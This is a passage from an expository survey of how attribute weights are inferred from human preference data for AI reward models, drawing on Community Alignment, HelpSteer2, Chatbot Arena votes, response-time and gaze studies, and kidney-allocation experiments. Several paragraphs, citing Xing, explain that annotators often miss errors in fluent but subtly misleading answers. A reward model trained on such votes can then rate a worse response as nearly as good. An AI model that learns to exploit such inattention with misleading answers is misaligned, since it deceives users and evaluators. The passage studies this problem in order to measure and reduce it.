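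Standardising the attributes can make harmlessness look unimportant even when the estimate is correct. If harmlessness has a weight of 3 per unit but differs in only ten of 1,000 pairs, by one unit each time, its difference has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Its weight per standard deviation is then only about 0.3. An attribute with a weight of 0.5 per unit and a standard deviation of 1 would rank higher, although it takes six units of that attribute to make up for one unit of harmlessness.

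### Community Alignment: when models share the same values

Scores can cluster at one end of a scale even if neither end is better. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a response that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every response they can choose from is secular, their choices can't show this difference.

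The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. The researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value scale.

The Community Alignment study focused on two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. Within every country, people's choices were spread widely over both scales, and the countries resembled one another.

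The models were much more alike than people. The researchers gave 21 models the same prompts and had GPT-4o classify the responses. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

That figure leaves out every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually duplicated one end of a scale. Including them moves people's scores towards self-expression, although many remain on the survival side. People's values therefore vary more than the models' responses do, but 41% is a poor measure of how many people like what the models write.

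People usually get several responses by sampling repeatedly from one model, with some randomness in its choice of words. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four responses produced this way contained a response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably make the values more varied.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%.

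To test whether the added variety made preferences learnable, the researchers created artificial annotators by having GPT-4o pick the response to each PRISM prompt that best expressed each of the four values. They trained a model on each value's choices, then had GPT-4o judge how often that model expressed the value better than the original model did. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B trained with DPO, where 50% means no improvement.

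| Value preferred | Four samples from one model | PRISM responses from 21 models | Four varied responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Varied responses from one model worked much better than ordinary responses from 21 models. The varied responses gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of four training methods, two models and four values. The exception was teaching the smaller model survival values through examples in the prompt.

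The experiment shows that these preferences are hard to learn without variety in the responses. But each artificial annotator cared about a single value, so there was no trade-off to estimate. The training data also included more examples of traditional and survival writing, so part of the improvement may come from learning how to write such responses. Testing a reward model on a common set of new pairs would separate learning to write them from learning which response the annotator prefers.

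The researchers used the same sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. The annotators, who are separate from the 15,000 survey participants, chose among four responses according to their own opinions. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. The dataset is better suited than most to estimating individual weights because it has varied responses, more than two options and repeated choices by the same person.

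Asking for responses with diverse values doesn't guarantee that those values vary independently. For instance, to separate religion from deference to authority, researchers would also need religious responses that are sceptical of authority and secular responses that defer to it.

### HelpSteer2: coherence near the top of the scale

HelpSteer2 allows a more direct check for crowded scores, because people rated each response on five attributes. NVIDIA built the dataset from 10,681 prompts with two responses each (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, only one annotator rated each response, and the responses came from a weaker model.

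The table compares HelpSteer with HelpSteer2. The last column gives the difference in helpfulness associated with a one-point difference in the attribute, calculated from the published correlations and standard deviations.

| Attribute | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Helpfulness per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.84 → 2.96 | 0.99 → 1.27 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.94 |
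| Coherence | 3.30 → 3.64 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.81 → 0.97 |
| Complexity | 1.44 → 1.70 | 0.82 → 0.70 | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 → 2.00 | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.27 → 0.10 |

If HelpSteer2's coherence ratings are whole numbers, their mean and standard deviation imply that between 69% and 73% of responses got the highest mark. If the two ratings in a pair were independent, both responses would get that mark in about half the pairs. That still leaves thousands of pairs to learn from, so the problem is much milder than in the example with ten useful pairs.

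The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the crowding. But a one-point difference in coherence went with a larger difference in helpfulness than before. The correlation fell because coherence varied less and helpfulness varied more for reasons unrelated to coherence.

Wang and colleagues instead interpret the lower correlations for complexity and verbosity as a sign that these attributes influenced annotators less. The per-point figures support this for verbosity but not for complexity. But none of these figures is a weight, because each also includes the effects of correlated attributes, and the two datasets used different prompts and rating procedures.

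Annotators also rated coherence less consistently than helpfulness. Even after the researchers had removed many inconsistent ratings, agreement was 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This inconsistency would probably shrink the estimated weight on coherence more than the weight on helpfulness.

People can see a difference between two responses that have the same rating. NVIDIA also collected direct preferences between the same responses (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. They may have noticed differences in helpfulness too small for a five-point scale, or chosen on other grounds.

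These preferences could be used to estimate weights, but the published training data are missing many of the most useful pairs. The researchers removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero because they considered them too uncertain for training. As in HH-RLHF, removing these near-ties also makes annotators look more consistent than they were.

### Weights chosen to suit a benchmark

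Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict HelpSteer2's five ratings, then combined the predictions into one score using the attribute weights that did best on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is labelled as better. The published weights therefore don't come from the preferences of HelpSteer2's annotators.

| Attribute | Weight for Nemotron-4 340B | Weight for Llama 3 70B |
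|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 |

One point of correctness makes up for 2.5 points of helpfulness in the larger model but only 1.2 in the smaller one. Both models learned from the same annotators, so this difference can't reflect what they cared about. It probably arises partly because helpfulness and correctness are so highly correlated (0.94) that many combinations of weights rank responses almost equally well.

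The search results also suggest that RewardBench hardly constrains the weights. For the larger model, searching in steps of 1 instead of 0.01 lowered the score by only 0.2%, and using helpfulness alone lowered it by 1.0%. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a newer model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0, compared with 92.4 for one trained on all five attributes. A developer who wants a high score can therefore reasonably use helpfulness alone. But this doesn't show that people are indifferent to coherence, since they may already have considered it when rating helpfulness.

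### When a preference is nearly certain

Small errors in near-certain preferences can cause large errors in predictions about other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) analyse this in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to C are the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. The table uses their example, in which people prefer B to C only 2% of the time.

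| A preferred to B | Log-odds | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.9 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.5% |

The paper reports 96% for the last prediction, but its own formula gives 99.5%. A change of two percentage points in the first column moves the prediction from even odds to near certainty. If A and B differ by one unit on a single attribute, the same change raises that attribute's estimated weight from 3.9 to 9.2.

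The sensitivity of the prediction, meaning how fast it changes as the probability of preferring A to B changes, can be written as

p_AC(1 − p_AC) / [p_AB(1 − p_AB)]

In the middle row this is about 22. The denominator is the variance of a choice between A and B, and near-certain choices are uninformative about weights because this variance is small. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit for the logistic curve and other smooth, symmetric curves.

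How much this matters depends on how common near-certain preferences are. Under Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, the sensitivity would exceed 10 in only 0.3% of cases if every combination of the two known probabilities were equally likely. But they found that a reward model from the HelpSteer2-Preference project gave the chosen response at least a 99% chance of winning in 21% of 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF. An OpenAssistant reward model did so in only 2% of the same pairs.

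These probabilities are the reward models' predictions, so they don't show that people's preferences were nearly certain. When the NVIDIA model gave one response at least about a 90% chance of being preferred, workers had chosen the other 31% of the time. For the OpenAssistant model, this happened under 6% of the time. Weights inferred from the NVIDIA model's probabilities would make these workers look far more consistent than they were.

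Xu and Kankanhalli also trained language models on artificial preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third. They included no comparisons between the first and third. Small changes in the data sometimes reversed the trained model's preference between those two. When the first animal instead beat the second only half the time, the model's preference changed more gradually. Some reversals happened where the theory didn't predict any, which the researchers suggest may be due to the models' existing biases or difficulties in training.

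They see a choice between modelling strong preferences accurately and weakening them to make predictions more stable. They also show that rankings of three or more options are less sensitive, though more expensive to collect. Weakening strong preferences would be a mistake for anyone trying to measure weights, because it makes large weights look smaller.

Asking people to compare A and C directly is better when possible. In the middle row of the table, 100 direct comparisons would give a standard error of 0.21 for the log-odds between A and C. With 100 comparisons of A and B and another 100 of B and C, it would be about 1.2, and even that figure is unreliable because we would expect only three of the 200 choices to go against the favourite.

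## Chatbot Arena votes: what annotators fail to notice

According to the information matrix, a pair that splits annotators evenly is more informative about weights than a lopsided one. But this assumes that annotators can see how the responses differ. If one response makes a false claim that most people overlook, votes may split evenly even though nearly everyone would reject the claim once they noticed it.

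Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds this possibility to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of choosing response A over response B become

η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value the person would find between the two responses after considering everything relevant. The attention factor β is zero or positive and can differ from pair to pair. The default η is any tendency to pick A regardless of Δ, such as a habit of choosing the response on the left or the one in a familiar format. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no default and uses the same attention factor for every pair.

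The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of getting the information it requires. If each unit of information about a pair takes effort κ, the attention factor is 1/κ, so people attend less to pairs that are harder to check. Xing uses the formula as an approximation because the theory implies it exactly only under special conditions.

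### Close pairs and hidden differences

Suppose annotators pick A over B 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.1. The responses may be close, with a difference in value of 0.1 and an attention factor of 1. Or the difference may be large but hidden, with a difference in value of 2 and an attention factor of 0.05. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a difference of 0.1. This is harmless in the first case, but in the second, a developer will train a system to treat a much worse response as almost equally good. Xing argues that hidden differences matter most for AI safety, since people can easily miss what is wrong with a fluent but subtly misleading answer.

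Collecting more votes is an inefficient remedy. One vote carries β²p(1 − p) units of information about the difference in value, so at the same p, cutting attention to 1/20 cuts the information to 1/400. Xing's lower bound implies that deciding which response in the hidden pair is better, with a 5% chance of error, takes at least 325 votes. With an attention factor of 1, a majority of three votes would be enough. The bound also assumes that there is no default. With a default of −0.2, the log-odds would be −0.1, and collecting more votes would increase confidence in the wrong answer.

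### The cycle test

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up from one pair to the next, and Xing uses this as a test. The test adds up the log-odds of each step around a loop of compared responses. Scores that fit exactly exist if and only if every loop adds up to zero. Equal attention multiplies all the log-odds by the same number, so the sums stay at zero, but uneven attention usually makes some of them nonzero.

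In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows one version, in which people compare the three pairs equally often.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention factor | First response wins | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 75.2% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 59.9% | 72.8% |

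The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, so no scores fit exactly. The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. B scores high because its advantage over C is easy to see. A has a larger advantage over C, but people seldom notice it.

Like fitted weights, the ranking depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compared A with B four times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would rank A first and predict that A beats B 55.8% of the time, even though nobody's choices would have changed.

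Passing the cycle test doesn't show that the scores measure value. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. Developers can create such data by having one system write "good" responses and another write "bad" ones, and the data would pass the test even though nobody had compared any responses.

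Some habits also become part of an answer's score. This happens, for example, if people favour concise answers out of habit and each answer's conciseness adds a fixed amount to its log-odds.

### Rival explanations for the same choices

Different combinations of value, attention and defaults can produce exactly the same choice probabilities. In the example, people chose A over B 59.9% of the time (log-odds of 0.4), and at least four explanations fit that result.

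| Explanation | Difference in value | Attention factor | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, but the difference is hard to see | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A is slightly better, and the difference is obvious | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| The responses are equally good, but people favour A's format | 0 | any | 0.4 |
| A is worse, but people favour its format | −1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Xing's proof works for any number of pairs. For any values and attention factors, one can calculate what they contribute to each pair's log-odds and set the default to the remainder. Every such explanation predicts the same votes, so a larger reward model or more votes can't help show which is right. Telling goals from errors in behaviour is a similar problem.

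If we rule out defaults, we can identify the direction of a preference but not its size. The majority then always favours the better response, so the last two explanations in the table fail. The first two still fit, as does every other positive difference in value, because we can set the attention factor to 0.4 divided by that difference.

### A valued attribute that looks unimportant

Xing assigns an attention factor to each pair of responses. To apply the result to weights, we can instead give each attribute its own factor. The fitted weight is then the attribute's true weight multiplied by its attention factor.

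Suppose that after careful checking, an annotator would put a weight of 3 on accuracy and 1 on brevity. Brevity is visible at a glance, so its attention factor is 1. Checking facts is slow, so the factor for accuracy is 0.1. Multiplying the weights by these factors gives fitted weights of 0.3 on accuracy and 1 on brevity. An auditor would conclude that brevity matters more than three times as much as accuracy to an annotator who actually cares three times as much about accuracy. If one response is a unit more accurate and the other a unit briefer, the annotator picks the more accurate one 33.2% of the time, but would pick it 88.1% of the time after carefully checking both.

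The usual diagnostics would not reveal the mistake. The choices fit the additive model perfectly and pass the cycle test, and the rank condition can hold as well. Even unlimited data would only identify the weights 0.3 and 1, which describe this annotator's choices but not what the annotator values.

Attention can also be all or nothing. If an annotator checks the facts in one pair out of ten and ignores accuracy in the rest, a response that is one unit more accurate and equally brief wins 54.5% of the time. A larger accuracy advantage could never raise this win rate above 55%, whereas the rate would keep rising if the annotator always gave accuracy the same small weight. Very inaccurate responses could therefore help distinguish the two explanations, except that people are also more likely to notice large errors.

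Transport economists face a similar problem when travellers seem to ignore an attribute. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) separates people who ignore an attribute from people who give it a small weight, and estimates that about 23% of its sample ignored waiting time. The estimate depends on assuming that nobody likes waiting. The paper also discusses evidence that models overstate how many people ignore an attribute when they allow too little variation in people's weights. Even a reliable estimate that some people gave waiting time zero weight would not show whether they failed to notice it or didn't mind it.

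### Cycles in the votes

Xing applied the cycle test to 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes between 64 language models. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. Xing kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, weighted by number of votes. Because chance alone produces some remainder, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. The remainder averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was rarely as large as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

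A single score per model therefore fits the votes closely but not exactly. Xing estimates that, after allowing for chance, using scores loses 0.0013 bits of information per vote, which corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in a win rate. This misfit doesn't mean that voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The example with three responses also fails the cycle test, even though every majority in it agrees with the same ranking.

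The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100, but it weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each model. The remainder was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% compared with the 4.5% expected by chance, though with so few votes this could be a coincidence (p = 0.088). Xing considers this suggestive because code is hard to evaluate, but mathematical answers are often hard to check too, and mathematical prompts showed no excess.

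### Mixed voters and similar models

Xing acknowledges that the votes don't establish limited attention as the cause. Each score is for a model rather than a response, so it combines many prompts and voters, and differences in voters' tastes can produce the same remainder. Suppose every voter pays full attention and follows the Bradley–Terry model, but half care only about accuracy and half only about brevity, with a weight of 2 in each case. Model A is one unit more accurate than model B and equally brief, while B is one unit briefer than model C and equally accurate. A beats B 69.0% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From those rates, the scores would predict that A beats C 83.3% of the time, but A wins 88.1% of the time because both groups prefer it.

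*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) lists three ways consistent preferences can produce apparent cycles: comparisons on several dimensions, correlated noise, and pooling different rankings. It uses the third to explain language models' inconsistent choices, and fits several sets of scores instead of one. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that people's preferences can differ so much that no single number describes a model's quality.

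*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They multiplied the difference between two models' scores by a factor that depends on how the models are related and equals 1 for unrelated models.

| Relationship between the models | Factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
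| Different sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

For example, based on their results against the same opponents, Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of their direct contests. Arena's style adjustment wouldn't correct this difference, because it adds to the log-odds rather than multiplying them.

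Bakshi and colleagues see this as evidence against the attention explanation, which they think predicts weaker preferences between models that are hard to tell apart. The pattern better fits an older idea that people compare near-copies on the few details where they differ. It counts against the idea that similarity hides differences. But Xing's model also allows high attention factors for near-copies, and a difference may stand out when everything else is the same.

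Ties complicate the comparison. Voters chose a tie in 44% of contests between versions of the same model and 35% of contests between unrelated models. If people who miss a difference tend to choose a tie, the remaining votes come mostly from people who noticed it. When Bakshi and colleagues included all ties in their model, the factor for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21.

They also can't separate the effect of similarity from differences in taste between voters. But their method avoids one of the problems in Xing's proof, which is that a separate factor for every pair could explain almost any votes. They tie the factors to facts established before anyone votes, such as which lab built each model. Researchers could study attention the same way if they knew something about each pair that affects how easily people see a difference but not how much they value it.

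### When the answers themselves are unstable

Xing's model assumes that each pair has a true difference in value, which careful thought would reveal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether annotators always have a preference to reveal. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They searched PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. Both datasets use 100-point scales, and the researchers counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

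By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is misleading because more than half of the pairs involved prompts that the researchers thought differed in harmfulness. Among the 281 pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

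In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the lack of any real opinion, and 14 to opinions formed on the spot from whatever came to mind. They based this on the content of the exchanges, without evidence of what people were thinking. People in PRISM also rated up to four responses on one screen, so the same reply may have received a different score because the responses shown with it had changed.

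The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated the prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention is the main cause of the inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks. But such checks mostly catch people who aren't reading at all, and a careful reader can still miss a subtle error. Repeating a question reveals answers that change, but it doesn't reveal an error that someone overlooks both times, because their answer stays the same.

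### Response times, gaze and stated strength

People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times may reveal information about the strength of a preference that choices don't. Xing tested this with data from 25 people who made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference in closeness each time. A choice provided 0.33 bits of information about the direction and size of the difference together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. Response time provided 0.035 bits about the size. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

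In the experiment, larger differences in angle are also easier to see, so it doesn't show that response times can distinguish pairs that are close in value from pairs whose differences are hard to notice. With AI responses, a large difference in value may be almost invisible.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a barrier that triggers a choice. In standard units, if evidence builds up at rate v and the barrier is a, the log-odds are 2av and the average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av). Someone with a barrier of 1 and a rate of 0.5 makes the same choices as someone with a barrier of 0.5 and a rate of 1, but takes four times as long. Response times can therefore separate a cautious person from one with a strong preference. But the rate depends both on how much people value a difference and on how easily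 they see it, so a difference they care little about can produce the same choices and times as one they care about but have trouble seeing.

*Time will tell* (2018) proves that choices and response times together can reveal which option someone prefers, without assuming a particular shape for the noise. Roughly, if someone chooses one option more often and doesn't choose the other much faster, they prefer the first. But this preference is still based on what the person noticed.

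Response times have been less useful for real AI feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models to learn both the direction and the strength of each preference. With simulated response times, their method matched an ordinary reward model with 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times from MultiPref didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to justify their choices and answer other questions. Using annotators' own labels of each preference as slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

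Data on how strongly annotators prefer a response and how often they agree may improve predictions, but neither reveals a difference that nobody noticed. Annotators can't report a strong preference based on an error they haven't seen, and if they all miss it, their votes may split as they would between two responses of similar quality.

Gaze is more direct evidence of attention. In the experiment with bars, looking at one bar a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it. This doesn't show that looking caused the choice, because people may look longer at the option they already favour.

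*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses gaze to estimate how much people value each attribute of an option. Thirty students each made 30 choices between mobile phone contracts described by six attributes while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They looked longest at the monthly fee (4.4 seconds on average) and least at the initial deposit (1.4 seconds). Adding gaze and response times to an additive model raised its accuracy on new choices by about 11 percentage points, to 82%.

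But the model assumes that people look longer at attributes they care about more, so it can't separate attention from value. This assumption is reasonable for contracts, where every attribute appears in a short table. It would be a poor assumption about accuracy in a long answer, where people may not know which sentence to check. There, gaze would be more useful for finding choices in which the annotator never looked at the sentence with the error, because those choices reveal little about how much the annotator values accuracy.

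Researchers could learn more by changing what annotators notice without changing the responses. Xing suggests experiments that vary the time, information and AI assistance available to annotators. For example, researchers could add a note to a random half of the pairs, pointing out a factual error. If an annotator has a true weight of 3 on accuracy and an attention factor of 0.1, the more accurate of two equally brief responses would win 57.4% of the time without the note. If the note made the annotator fully attend to the error, that response would win 95.3% of the time. If the annotator already saw every error and had a true weight of only 0.3, it would win 57.4% of the time with or without the note.

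A note might also make annotators think they are supposed to reward accuracy. Adding notes about trivial errors to other pairs would help measure this effect, since annotators who choose by their own values should mostly ignore those notes.

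## Kidney allocation: people who use thresholds and strict priorities

An annotator who notices every difference between two responses may still not add those differences up. Some people decide on one attribute alone, or ignore an attribute until it passes a certain level. Preference datasets seldom record how people decide, so the clearest evidence comes from studies that ask which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Researchers run these studies partly to bring the public's moral views into allocation software. They describe each patient by a short list of attributes, such as the years of life the transplant would add and the time already spent waiting, so everyone sees the same values and nobody has to score a text first.

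### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public. Each person compared three pairs of patients and explained their reasoning. In the first pair, each patient had the advantage on one of two attributes that the person had called relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone.

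Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or other non-linear rules. The table gives examples from the interviews and shows whether the additive model can accommodate each rule.

| Rule | Example | Does it fit the additive model? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on an attribute | Having dependents matters, but one or two makes no difference | Yes, if the researcher scores dependents as yes or no |
| Interaction | Dependents matter only when the patient is young | Yes, if the researcher adds an attribute that combines the two |
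| Ignoring small differences | Two more years on the waiting list is too little to count | No |
| Strict priority | Years of life come first, and dependents count only if the years are close | Only over a limited range |

The researcher has to know about the first two rules to allow for them. Six attributes form 15 two-way combinations, so a model that includes them all has 21 weights instead of six. Thresholds also vary between participants. Several had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and counted waiting time only from about that point. They would care much more about the difference between four and six years than between one and three, although both are two years, so attribute differences alone don't contain the information they used.

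In difficult comparisons, eight participants chose by a single prominent attribute and four gave each patient points. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years and had a dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. One participant chose B for the extra years. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer. Neither traded one attribute against another, but a researcher who pooled their choices would see a split vote and could mistake it for a close trade-off. If 60% of people always put years of life first and 40% always put waiting time first, every conflict between the two splits 60–40, however large the differences are. Varying the size of the differences would therefore reveal these strict priorities, because the split would not change.

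People may not decide the way they say they do. When interviewers asked participants which of five descriptions was closest to their own decision strategy, many chose assigning weights, though they could not give precise numbers. Some of them confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. Each person made only three choices, so Keswani and colleagues couldn't check whether the rules people stated predicted their choices.

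### How often people repeat a choice

A rule can be identified only if people keep to it. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people to make 60 kidney choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and attributes in a different order. The table shows the second of the paper's two studies, which had 82 participants and repeated each of the six pairs twice per session. Stability is the share of a person's answers that match their more frequent choice.

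| Pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Hard 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the easy pairs, nearly every attribute favoured the same patient, while the hard ones were conflict pairs. The changes were more common when people found a pair difficult. Accidental selections don't explain them, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

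On the second hard pair, most of the disagreement was between people rather than within one person's answers. If everyone had had the same 52.9% chance of choosing the more popular patient, each person's more frequent choice would have made up about 59% of their 20 answers. The actual figure was 86.4%, so most people had a settled view.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to each session separately and found that the best-fitting model often differed between sessions. They suggest that people may change how they decide. Four of the 20 interviewees did so within a single conversation, by changing their minds about whether an attribute was relevant. But a fit to about 60 choices is imprecise, so some of the differences between sessions could have arisen even if people's rules stayed the same.

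### Weights that imitate a strict priority

Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) stress in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* that a lexicographic rule allows no compensation. The rule uses less important attributes only to break ties, so a patient who is worse on the first attribute can't make up for it by being better on the second, however large the difference. Such a rule has no trade-off ratio, but a set of ordinary weights can produce exactly the same choices.

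Suppose each patient either has or lacks each of three desirable attributes, so the difference between two patients on any attribute is 1, 0 or −1. With weights of (4, 2, 1), an advantage on the first attribute outweighs disadvantages on both of the others, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. An advantage on the second outweighs a disadvantage on the third. Weights of (100, 2, 1) lead to the same choice in every possible pair, and so does strict priority.

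| Difference on the three attributes | Strict priority | Sum with (4, 2, 1) | Sum with (100, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1) | A | 1 | 97 |
| (1, −1, 0) | A | 2 | 98 |
| (0, 1, −1) | A | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | B | −1 | −97 |

If the person never errs, even unlimited choices identify only the order of the attributes, not the ratios between their weights. The choices show that the first weight exceeds the sum of the other two and that the second exceeds the third. They can't show that the first attribute counts twice as much as the second, because infinitely many other ratios fit them equally well.

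The general condition depends on the range of each attribute. List the attributes from most to least important. Let sₖ be the smallest non-zero difference that can occur in attribute k, and Lₖ the largest. If every combination of differences can occur, positive weights reproduce the strict priority exactly when, for every attribute except the last,

wₖsₖ > wₖ₊₁Lₖ₊₁ + wₖ₊₂Lₖ₊₂ + … + w_K L_K

For weights to reproduce a strict priority, the smallest possible advantage on an attribute must outweigh the largest possible disadvantages on all lower-ranked attributes combined. For example, someone might rank three of the attributes that Boerstler and colleagues used, with years of life first, dependents second and waiting time third. Differences in waiting time went up to 6 years, differences in dependents ranged from 1 to 3, and the smallest difference in years of life was 5. If a year of waiting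 has a weight of 1, a dependent needs a weight above 6, say 7. A year of life then needs a weight above (3 × 7 + 6)/5 = 5.4. So weights of 5.5, 7 and 1 reproduce the strict priority perfectly in that study.

These weights no longer match the strict chooser's decisions once the differences change. If one patient would gain only four more years while the other has three more dependents and has waited six years longer, the second patient scores higher under the weights, by 27 to 22, but the strict chooser still picks the first. If the difference in years of life could be arbitrarily small, no finite weights would reproduce the strict priority in every pair. A strict priority is therefore easiest to detect in pairs that set a very small advantage on the top attribute against very large disadvantages on the others. Even then, a finite set of choices can only show that the weight on the top attribute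 is above some level.

Distinguishing a strict (lexicographic) priority from caring about only one attribute requires a different kind of pair, in which the two patients tie on the top attribute and differ on another. Someone with a strict priority will then prefer one of the patients, while someone who cares only about the top attribute will have no preference.

Goswami and colleagues mention that some researchers in health care deleted responses that looked lexicographic before analysing their data. The remaining responses may fit the additive model better, but the resulting weights describe only the people who make trade-offs.

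### What errors add

Errors make strict priority detectable but also easier to overlook. Suppose someone follows a lexicographic rule on two attributes and picks the wrong patient 5% of the time, whatever the pair. If a researcher fits the additive model to equal numbers of the first four kinds of pair in the table, the best-fitting weights are 3.6 and 1.6.

| Difference on the two attributes | Strict priority with 5% errors: A wins | Linear fit: A wins |
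|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 95% | 97% |
| (0, 1) | 95% | 84% |
| (1, 1) | 95% | 99.5% |
| (1, −1) | 95% | 88% |
| (1, −3), not in the data | 95% | 22% |

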